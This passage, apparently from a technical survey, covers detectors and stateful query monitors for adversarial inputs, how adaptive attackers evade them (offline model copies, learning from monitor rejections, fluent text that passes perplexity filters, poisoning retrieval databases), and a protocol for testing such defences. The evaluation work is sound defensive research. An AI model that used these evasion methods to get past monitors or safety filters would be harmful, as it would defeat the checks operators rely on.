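Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed the idea for image classifiers. Their monitor stores each account's recent queries and handles a new one as follows:

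1. Turn the image into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists to slightly rotated, shifted or brightened versions of one picture.
2. Find the 50 stored queries whose lists are closest to the new one, and average the distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, report an attack, clear the account's history and ban the account.

They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of a large set of harmless images arriving in random order, and noted that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

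The monitor was tested on two attacks that use only the model's decision. One estimates gradients from many nearby queries and needed 325,200 queries on average, which triggered 6,377 detections. The other starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, much like the hard-label attacks on text. It needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both attacks triggered one detection per 51 queries, the monitor's maximum rate, because it needs 50 stored queries for comparison and starts again after each detection. Both attacks still eventually succeeded every time, so the defence works by making the attacker pay for hundreds or thousands of new accounts.

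Text attacks need fewer queries, so they would trigger fewer alarms. If the monitor worked equally well on text, TextFooler's average of 110 queries on a short film review would trigger it twice, and FlipJev's median of 1,380 would trigger it 27 times. The 12-query search on the prize message would finish before the monitor had enough history to raise an alarm. Comparing each query with fewer neighbours would catch shorter searches, but it would also flag more harmless users, who are more likely to send two similar texts than 51.

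Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, need only one earlier query that is similar enough. Their system turns each query into a fingerprint:

1. Round the input's numbers, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the input and compute a hash of each section, a short code from which nobody can recover the content.
3. Keep a small selection of the hashes and count how many match those of any earlier query, from any account.

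In tests on images, Li and colleagues detected most attacks after two to six queries. Storing hashes also reduces the privacy risk, because the operator does not have to keep users' inputs.

A later version of Blacklight for text replaces each word with its embedding and then proceeds in the same way. On film reviews, it detected TextBugger, TextFooler and a hard-label attack after an average of two queries. It recognised more than 99% of their queries, and no attack succeeded when the service rejected the recognised queries. Without the defence, the three attacks succeeded on 86% to 100% of the reviews.

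The false positive rate was 0.49%, so 10 million queries would produce about 49,000 false alarms. Film reviews are also an easy case, because different people wrote them about different films. But a mail filter receives newsletters, receipts and replies that quote the whole previous message, and a developer may submit the same test sentences after every change to a program. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) objects more generally that harmless queries can be very similar, which makes comparison with individual earlier queries unreliable.

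Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They ran Blacklight on three collections of harmless data and found no false matches, even among 117,577 photographs of landmarks. By the same rule of thumb as before, the false-match rate for such photographs is below about 0.003%. But these collections contain distinct test examples, while people resend things in real traffic.

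A monitor can separate a search from a harmless batch of similar queries by checking whether the sender reacts to the answers. A search chooses each query according to the last result, whereas a company sending out a newsletter doesn't adjust it after each copy. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers in two stages. The first finds groups of similar queries, and the second looks for a dependence over time in the probabilities that the model returned. On streams that mixed attacks with harmless queries, the monitor detected every attack with a false positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for another recent system.

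A 6% rate is still far too high for automatic bans. Lee and colleagues also expect the probabilities for successive frames of a harmless video to be independent, which seems doubtful when the scene hardly changes. The idea may suit text better, since the order in which a newsletter's copies arrive is unrelated to the filter's scores, but that would need to be tested separately.

### When the search runs on the attacker's own copy

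None of these monitors can detect a search that never contacts the service. An attacker who has the model's weights, or a similar model, can run thousands of queries on a private computer and send only the finished text. The service receives one query and has no earlier ones to compare it with. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot detect such attacks and suggest combining it with a model trained to resist them.

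An attacker can get a similar model by training one on the target's scores, as happened to Proofpoint, an email security company. According to Eykholt and colleagues, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent a large number of emails, trained a copy of the filter on the scores, and used the copy to design emails that got past the original. The emails sent to collect scores can all be different, so a monitor for near-identical queries may not detect this step either. Removing the scores from the headers would have made the copy much harder to train.

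However, text found by an offline search may not work on the real system. The earlier transfer results suggest that it is more likely to work if the model used in the search and the real one learned from the same data. A filter built on a popular open model and a public dataset is therefore much easier to attack this way than one trained on private data.

FlipJev's search for a universal trigger, in this case a suffix, could use 50,000 queries on ten texts, which a monitor should detect. But each later use of the suffix takes only one query on a new text. If many people use it, the windows that cover the suffix will produce matching hashes, and the operator can find it by its volume, as Microsoft found the split words.

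### Choosing a response

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next.

| Response | Effect on a harmless message | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| log | none | counting, and investigating later |
| repair | usually none, but unusual text may suffer | hidden characters |
| second model | a short delay | sorting out the first detector's errors |
| human review | a longer delay, and a stranger reads it | doubtful cases and new kinds of attack |
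| block | the message does not arrive | nearly certain cases |

Logging flagged inputs is practical even at a false positive rate of 1%, and an alarm on the volume of flagged inputs needs only those logs. Neither stops an attack by itself, so they make most sense where other layers already catch most attacks.

Repair suits hidden characters because it can restore the model's answer without accusing anyone. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters made one detector of machine-written text wrongly flag 98.5% of human-written texts, and removing them brought this down to 1.0%. Look-alike letters were harder to repair. The full confusables list from Technical Standard 39 reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for a hand-picked table of 47 pairs, but it also raised false accusations on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. The smaller table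 did so for none.

A second model can be slower and use more compute than the first, because it only examines flagged messages. In the first row of the table at the start, it would receive 100,000 harmless messages and 90 attacks. If it also has a 1% false positive rate and catches 90% of attacks, 1,000 false alarms and 81 attacks remain. This assumes the two models' errors are unrelated. If both react to rare words, the second will flag most of the first one's false alarms again.

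Human reviewers can recognise an attack that no rule describes, as Microsoft's researchers did when they looked at a sample. But a reviewer who sees only the displayed text cannot spot a homoglyph or a tag character, so the review page has to show the code points. Reviewers also need to find a real attack now and then, or they will start to approve everything.

Blocking is the only response that reliably keeps the message from its target, but it also harms innocent senders most. The attacker also learns at once that the detector fired. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying an account's ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it.

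An operator can also combine the responses. Eykholt and colleagues compare a monitored model with a login page, which temporarily locks an account after too many wrong passwords. Similarly, an operator could respond to a suspicious query by monitoring more closely or lowering the query limit, and block only later. Network security poses the same dilemma, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for some time before responding.

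Waiting for a second alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. A harmless user who sends 20 messages a day to a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm that day, but only a 0.02% chance of two or more. These figures again hold only if the errors are unrelated, so waiting doesn't help a user whose surname sets off the detector in every message.

### Setting the threshold

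If people review the alarms, the threshold depends on how many they can review. Suppose they can handle 500 messages a day out of 10 million. Nearly all messages are harmless, so the false positive rate can be at most about 500 / 10,000,000, or 0.005%. The operator can run the detector on a normal day's traffic without acting on the results, then set the threshold at the 500th highest score. Using several weeks of traffic is safer, because traffic changes between weekdays and weekends.

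The operator then needs to know how many attacks the detector still catches at that threshold. To find out, they can mix known adversarial inputs into a copy of the traffic and count how many score above it. Perhaps only 40 of 100 do, whereas a looser threshold would catch 90. The reviewers would then find 40 attacks among 500 messages, or one in every 12 or 13. If that is not enough, the operator needs more reviewers, a second model or a better detector.

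For automatic blocking, the relevant limit is the harm done by each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a flagged message is an attack, F the harm from blocking a harmless message, and M the harm from letting an attack through. Blocking does less expected harm when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message, p has to exceed 1/21, or 4.8%. The alarms in the table at the start fall well short of this at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but meet it on average at 0.01%.

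The average can still be misleading, because messages just above the threshold are less likely to be attacks than those far above it. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold so that the detector flags 1,000 messages instead of 500, and the number of attacks among them rises from 40 to 55. The average is now 5.5%, still above the limit. But only 15 of the additional 500 messages, or 3%, are attacks, so blocking those 500 does more harm than good.

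## Testing the alarm against an attacker who knows about it

A detector that catches 95% of the texts from last year's attacks may only show that those attacks produced odd texts. Their designers had no reason to avoid the oddity if no detector was looking for it. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and includes it in the search. Write s for the detector's score and τ for the threshold above which it flags a text. The attacker now looks for a text x′ such that

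- x′ is in C(x),
- f(x′) ≠ f(x),
- h(x′) = h(x), and
- s(x′) ≤ τ.

The only new condition is that the text must also evade the detector. In the invented example, a Cyrillic letter in "free" lowered the spam probability of the prize message to 0.40, and the wording "Claim your gratis reward now" lowered it to 0.46. Both versions get past the filter. A search that ignores the detector returns the Cyrillic version because its spam probability is lower, and the mixed-script check catches it. An adaptive search discards that version and returns the "gratis" one. The detector scores 100% in the first test and 0% in the second, although neither the detector nor the filter has changed.

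*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who may use every detail of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and that testing against them is of very limited use. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* considers such tests a useful baseline, but its own experiments include the defence in the attacker's search.

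### Ten detectors for images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten published detectors for altered images. They considered three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know that there is a detector, another knows how it works but has to train a copy, and a third has the detector itself. For the third, they usually added the detector to the quantity that the search minimises:

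size of the change + c × (classifier loss + detector penalty)

The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the two systems relative to keeping the change small. The penalty is zero once the detector accepts the image.

The table shows the average size of the change that the search needed on images of handwritten digits. Without a detector, it was 2.05.

| Detector | Change needed to evade it | Increase |
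|---|---|---|
| classifier retrained with an extra class for altered images | 2.26 | 10% |
| separate neural network | 2.31 | 13% |
| density of the classifier's features | 3.81 | 86% |
| disagreement between randomised runs | 3.68 | 80% |

The first two detectors caught at least 98% of the altered images when the attacker did not know about them, but every attack succeeded when the attacker did. The density detector, which is related to the density-based methods for text, forced the attacker to make changes large enough for people to start noticing. But it failed on small colour photographs even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it, because it rated 80% of the altered photographs as more normal than the originals.

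The last detector runs the image through the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. They found that the search worked poorly with the scale of the detector's score. With a better search goal, 98% of the attacks succeeded. Stopping after the first attempt would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

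Later defences also needed to be tested with attacks designed for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) designed such attacks for thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences. It argues that a convincing claim that a technique works needs a strong adaptive test, but it doesn't claim that the techniques behind these defences are worthless.

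### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting tampering with an input is as hard as classifying the input correctly despite the tampering, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the perturbation.

Suppose a spam filter with a detector can cope with any four character edits. This means that it accepts the original message and labels it correctly, and that it either flags each altered version or labels it correctly too. From this system one can build a classifier that never refuses to answer and copes with any two edits. It handles a message as follows:

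1. Run the filter and the detector. If the detector accepts the message, return the filter's label.
2. If the detector flags it, go through all texts within two edits of the message until the detector accepts one. Return the filter's label for that text.
3. If the detector accepts none of them, guess.

If an attacker makes two edits to the prize message and the detector accepts the altered version, the filter labels it correctly, because two edits are within the limit of four. If the detector flags it, step 2 is certain to find an acceptable text, because the original is two edits away. The search may find a different text first, but that text is at most two edits from the altered message and therefore at most four from the original, so the filter labels it correctly too. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, which is why a code that can detect four errors can correct two.

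The new classifier is far too slow to use. With 95 printable characters, there are up to 25 million texts within two edits of a 25-character message. Checking them all at a thousand queries a second would take about seven hours.

The result is still useful for judging claims. Tramèr points out that nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust by giving them more computing time, and that a lack of training data seems to be the tighter limit. An extraordinary claim for a detector therefore deserves as much doubt as the same claim for a classifier. To compare the two, he adds up the ways in which a system with a detector can fail:

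robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (classifier's normal error rate + false positive rate + share of attacks missed)

Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. For example, one image detector had error rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which add up to 44% and so imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% against perturbations half as large. Most of the 14 papers had not tested their detector against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the detector and tries to evade it.

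The proof does not rule out a strong detector, because people already classify slightly altered inputs correctly, which shows that robust classifiers can exist. The proof also leaves open whether some tasks allow a fast detector but no fast robust classifier. The factor of two is a real advantage for detection. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, one classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on small photographs, and a detector reached 37% against perturbations twice as large.

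For text, the argument works best with character edits. It requires that the distance between two texts never exceed the sum of their distances to a third, which is true of edit distance. Permitted synonym swaps lack this property, since "loose" can replace "free" and "baggy" can replace "loose", but "baggy" cannot replace "free". Even with character edits, four changes can reverse a message's meaning, so no system should give the same label to every text within four edits of a message. The proof is therefore useful as a plausibility check for text detectors, but it doesn't set a strict limit on them.

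### Fluent texts that pass a perplexity filter

Some attacks on text evade a detector without being designed to. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents in retrieval systems' databases, which made the systems' answers fluent but uninformative. A language model wrote the documents, and the search that improved them did not use perplexity.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the perplexity of the planted documents with that of clean passages. The table shows the AUC and what it means for a random pair of one planted document and one clean passage.

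| Dataset | AUC | Planted text looks odder in |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 0.548 | 55% of pairs |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.760 | 76% of pairs |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 0.197 | 20% of pairs |

On Natural Questions, the filter was barely better than chance. On HotpotQA, it provided some information, but useful thresholds also flagged many clean passages. On FiQA, it was worse than chance because the clean passage was the less probable one in about 80% of pairs, so a filter would mostly flag clean text.

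An operator could reverse the rule and flag text that is unusually predictable. That would raise the AUC on FiQA to 0.803 but lower it on HotpotQA to 0.240, so the operator would have to know in advance which rule suits the database. The reversed rule would probably also flag text by people who write simply, as the detectors of machine-written text did.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) adapted their attack to evade a perplexity filter. Their planted texts at first had higher perplexity than clean ones, which is the difference such a filter relies on. After a simple change, the planted texts had lower perplexity than the clean ones, and the system still retrieved them. The defence tests covered only retrieval, so they don't show whether the changed texts still influenced the system's final output.

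Paraphrasing the user's question also helped little. It lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10% on most datasets, and an adapted search restored the rate. This weakens the case for paraphrasing, which had completely stopped the emoticon attack in a test where the attacker did not adapt.

Adaptive attacks also work against defences that don't rely on perplexity. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

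### Searches that avoid the query monitor

Monitors that look for a stream of similar queries have the same weakness. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four of them, including Blacklight and the monitor by Chen and colleagues. Earlier adaptive attacks disguised each query, for instance by rotating the image slightly, and had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues instead used the monitor's rejections. Each rejection gives some information about how similar queries can be before the monitor rejects them, and the search can use it to adjust later queries.

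This method raised the success rate of the best attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% against each of the four monitors, on several datasets and with a practical number of queries. The success rate also stayed high against several modified monitors. Like the randomised detector, this defence had withstood one adaptive attack and then failed against a better one.

These experiments used images and, for one monitor, malware, so they do not show how well the method would work on text. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image slightly, but a text offers fewer ways to vary a query without changing the information the search gets from it. This difference might help the monitor, but the high detection rates for the text version of Blacklight are not evidence that it does, because they came from tests against standard attacks.

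Operators can respond by counting less similar queries as a match, but this flags more harmless users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. The trade-off is probably especially severe for a mail filter, because harmless mail is repetitive. Delaying bans at random, as Chen and colleagues suggested, would at least let the attacker learn less from each one.

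### What evasion costs the attacker

A detector that an adaptive attacker can evade may still be worth running if evasion is hard enough. The best measurements of this difficulty come from Carlini and Wagner's work on images. On handwritten digits, the change needed to evade detection grew by between 10% and 86%. On colour photographs, the randomised detector forced a change about five times as large, but people still could not see it, so having to make a larger change does not necessarily hinder the attacker.

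Comparable figures for text are scarce. TextFooler's success rate fell sharply under stricter quality limits, which suggests that an extra condition can make an attack harder, although those limits were not a detector. *From Insight to Exploit* gives a better idea of the financial cost. Of its rewriting attacks, run with GPT-4o, DyDec cost $0.07 per message and the simpler StaDec cost $0.015. DyDec succeeded on about half of the spam messages, so each success cost roughly $0.14.

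Rewriting a spam message costs 7 cents with DyDec or 1.5 cents with StaDec, so rewriting a million separately would cost $70,000 or $15,000. The spammer could instead rewrite one message and send a million copies, but the operator could then find the copies by their volume. Injected instructions avoid this expense because the same text works on many messages, but a language model detected all of them when prompted with a simple question.

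Rewriting may also remove part of the attacker's message. Many of the rewrites left out links and phone numbers, which a spammer would have to put back, and the restored text may no longer pass the filter. However, between 68% and 100% of DyDec's successful texts also misled a classifier that the search had not used, so an attacker can do much of the work without contacting the real target.

In attacks on retrieval systems, each malicious document affects only a few questions. Zhang and colleagues made each document for a single question, and report that one document often affected three to five related questions. To spoil the answers to thousands of unrelated questions, an attacker would have to get hundreds of documents or more into the database. The search for adversarial text is a small obstacle, since Chang and colleagues say theirs cost as little as $0.21 per question.

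Many attackers also take time to adapt. The loan-spam campaign used invisible characters for about three months before it largely dropped them. During such a period, even a simple check is useful, and the operator can learn from its logs what the sender is doing.

Several checks are harder to pass than one if they react to different things. Suppose a search finds 1,000 texts that flip the model's answer, and each of three checks lets 10% of them through. If the checks are independent, about one text passes all three. If all three react to rare words, the same 100 texts may pass every time. Using a second neural network as a detector adds little variety, and Carlini and Wagner found such detectors the least effective of those they tested.

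Whole-text perplexity missed every SMS spam message that the rewriting attacks, DyDec and StaDec, aimed at GPT-4o. Paraphrasing the same messages before classification restored the correct label for 22% of DyDec's rewrites and 40% of StaDec's. For toxic comments, it restored the correct label for only 1% and 8%, respectively, probably because language models tend to soften such comments when paraphrasing them. Neither attack was designed to survive paraphrasing, so an attack designed to do so would probably succeed more often.

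### A test protocol

A fair test has to measure both how often an adaptive attacker succeeds and how much harder the detector makes the attack. A tester can do this in seven steps:

1. Choose the thresholds on clean texts before running any attack, one for each false positive rate of interest, and don't adjust them afterwards. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, but a busy service also needs results at much lower rates.
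2. Run the search against the model without the detector. This gives the baseline, and shows that the search works at all.
3. Run it again with the detector in the search goal. Begin with an attacker who has full access to the detector. If a strong search of this kind fails, attackers who know less should fail too. If it succeeds, repeat the test with an attacker who sees only the service's responses.
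4. Count a success only if the text flips the model's answer, stays below the threshold and keeps its original label for human readers.
5. Report the success rate at several query budgets.
6. Repeat the test on languages and kinds of perturbation that played no part in the detector's development.
7. After any change to the detector, start again with a search adapted to the new version.

The results might look like this, with invented success rates.

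| Queries per text | No detector | Detector, 0.1% false positives | Detector, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 50% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 71% | 63% |

When the attacker has 100 queries, the detector, set to a 1% false positive rate, prevents more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With 10,000 queries, it prevents about one in seven. The attacker needs 100 queries to succeed on roughly 30% of texts without the detector and 1,000 with it, so the detector makes the search about ten times as long. If a query monitor is also running, the extra queries give it more to detect. Reporting only the first row would overstate the protection, while the last row alone doesn't show the delay.

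Testers should also combine the results of different attacks text by text, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends. Suppose a word-swapping attack succeeds on 40 of 100 texts and a character attack on 35, with 20 texts in both groups. An attacker who tries both succeeds on 55 texts, compared with 40 for the better attack alone. If every attack fails, the tester should try a different search goal before concluding that the detector works, since changing the goal exposed the randomised detector's weakness.

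For step 6, the tester can leave one kind of perturbation at a time out of the detector's development, then test on it. For example, if the developers used homoglyphs and misspellings, the tester should try synonym swaps and added phrases. The tester should also try languages the developers didn't use, and measure the false positive rate again in each.

*Obfuscated Gradients* compares the final adaptive attack to the test data that developers hold back until a model is finished. Step 7 requires a new search for the same reason. Developers who keep adjusting a detector until one attack fails have fitted it to that attack, so its failure is weak evidence that the next attack will fail too.
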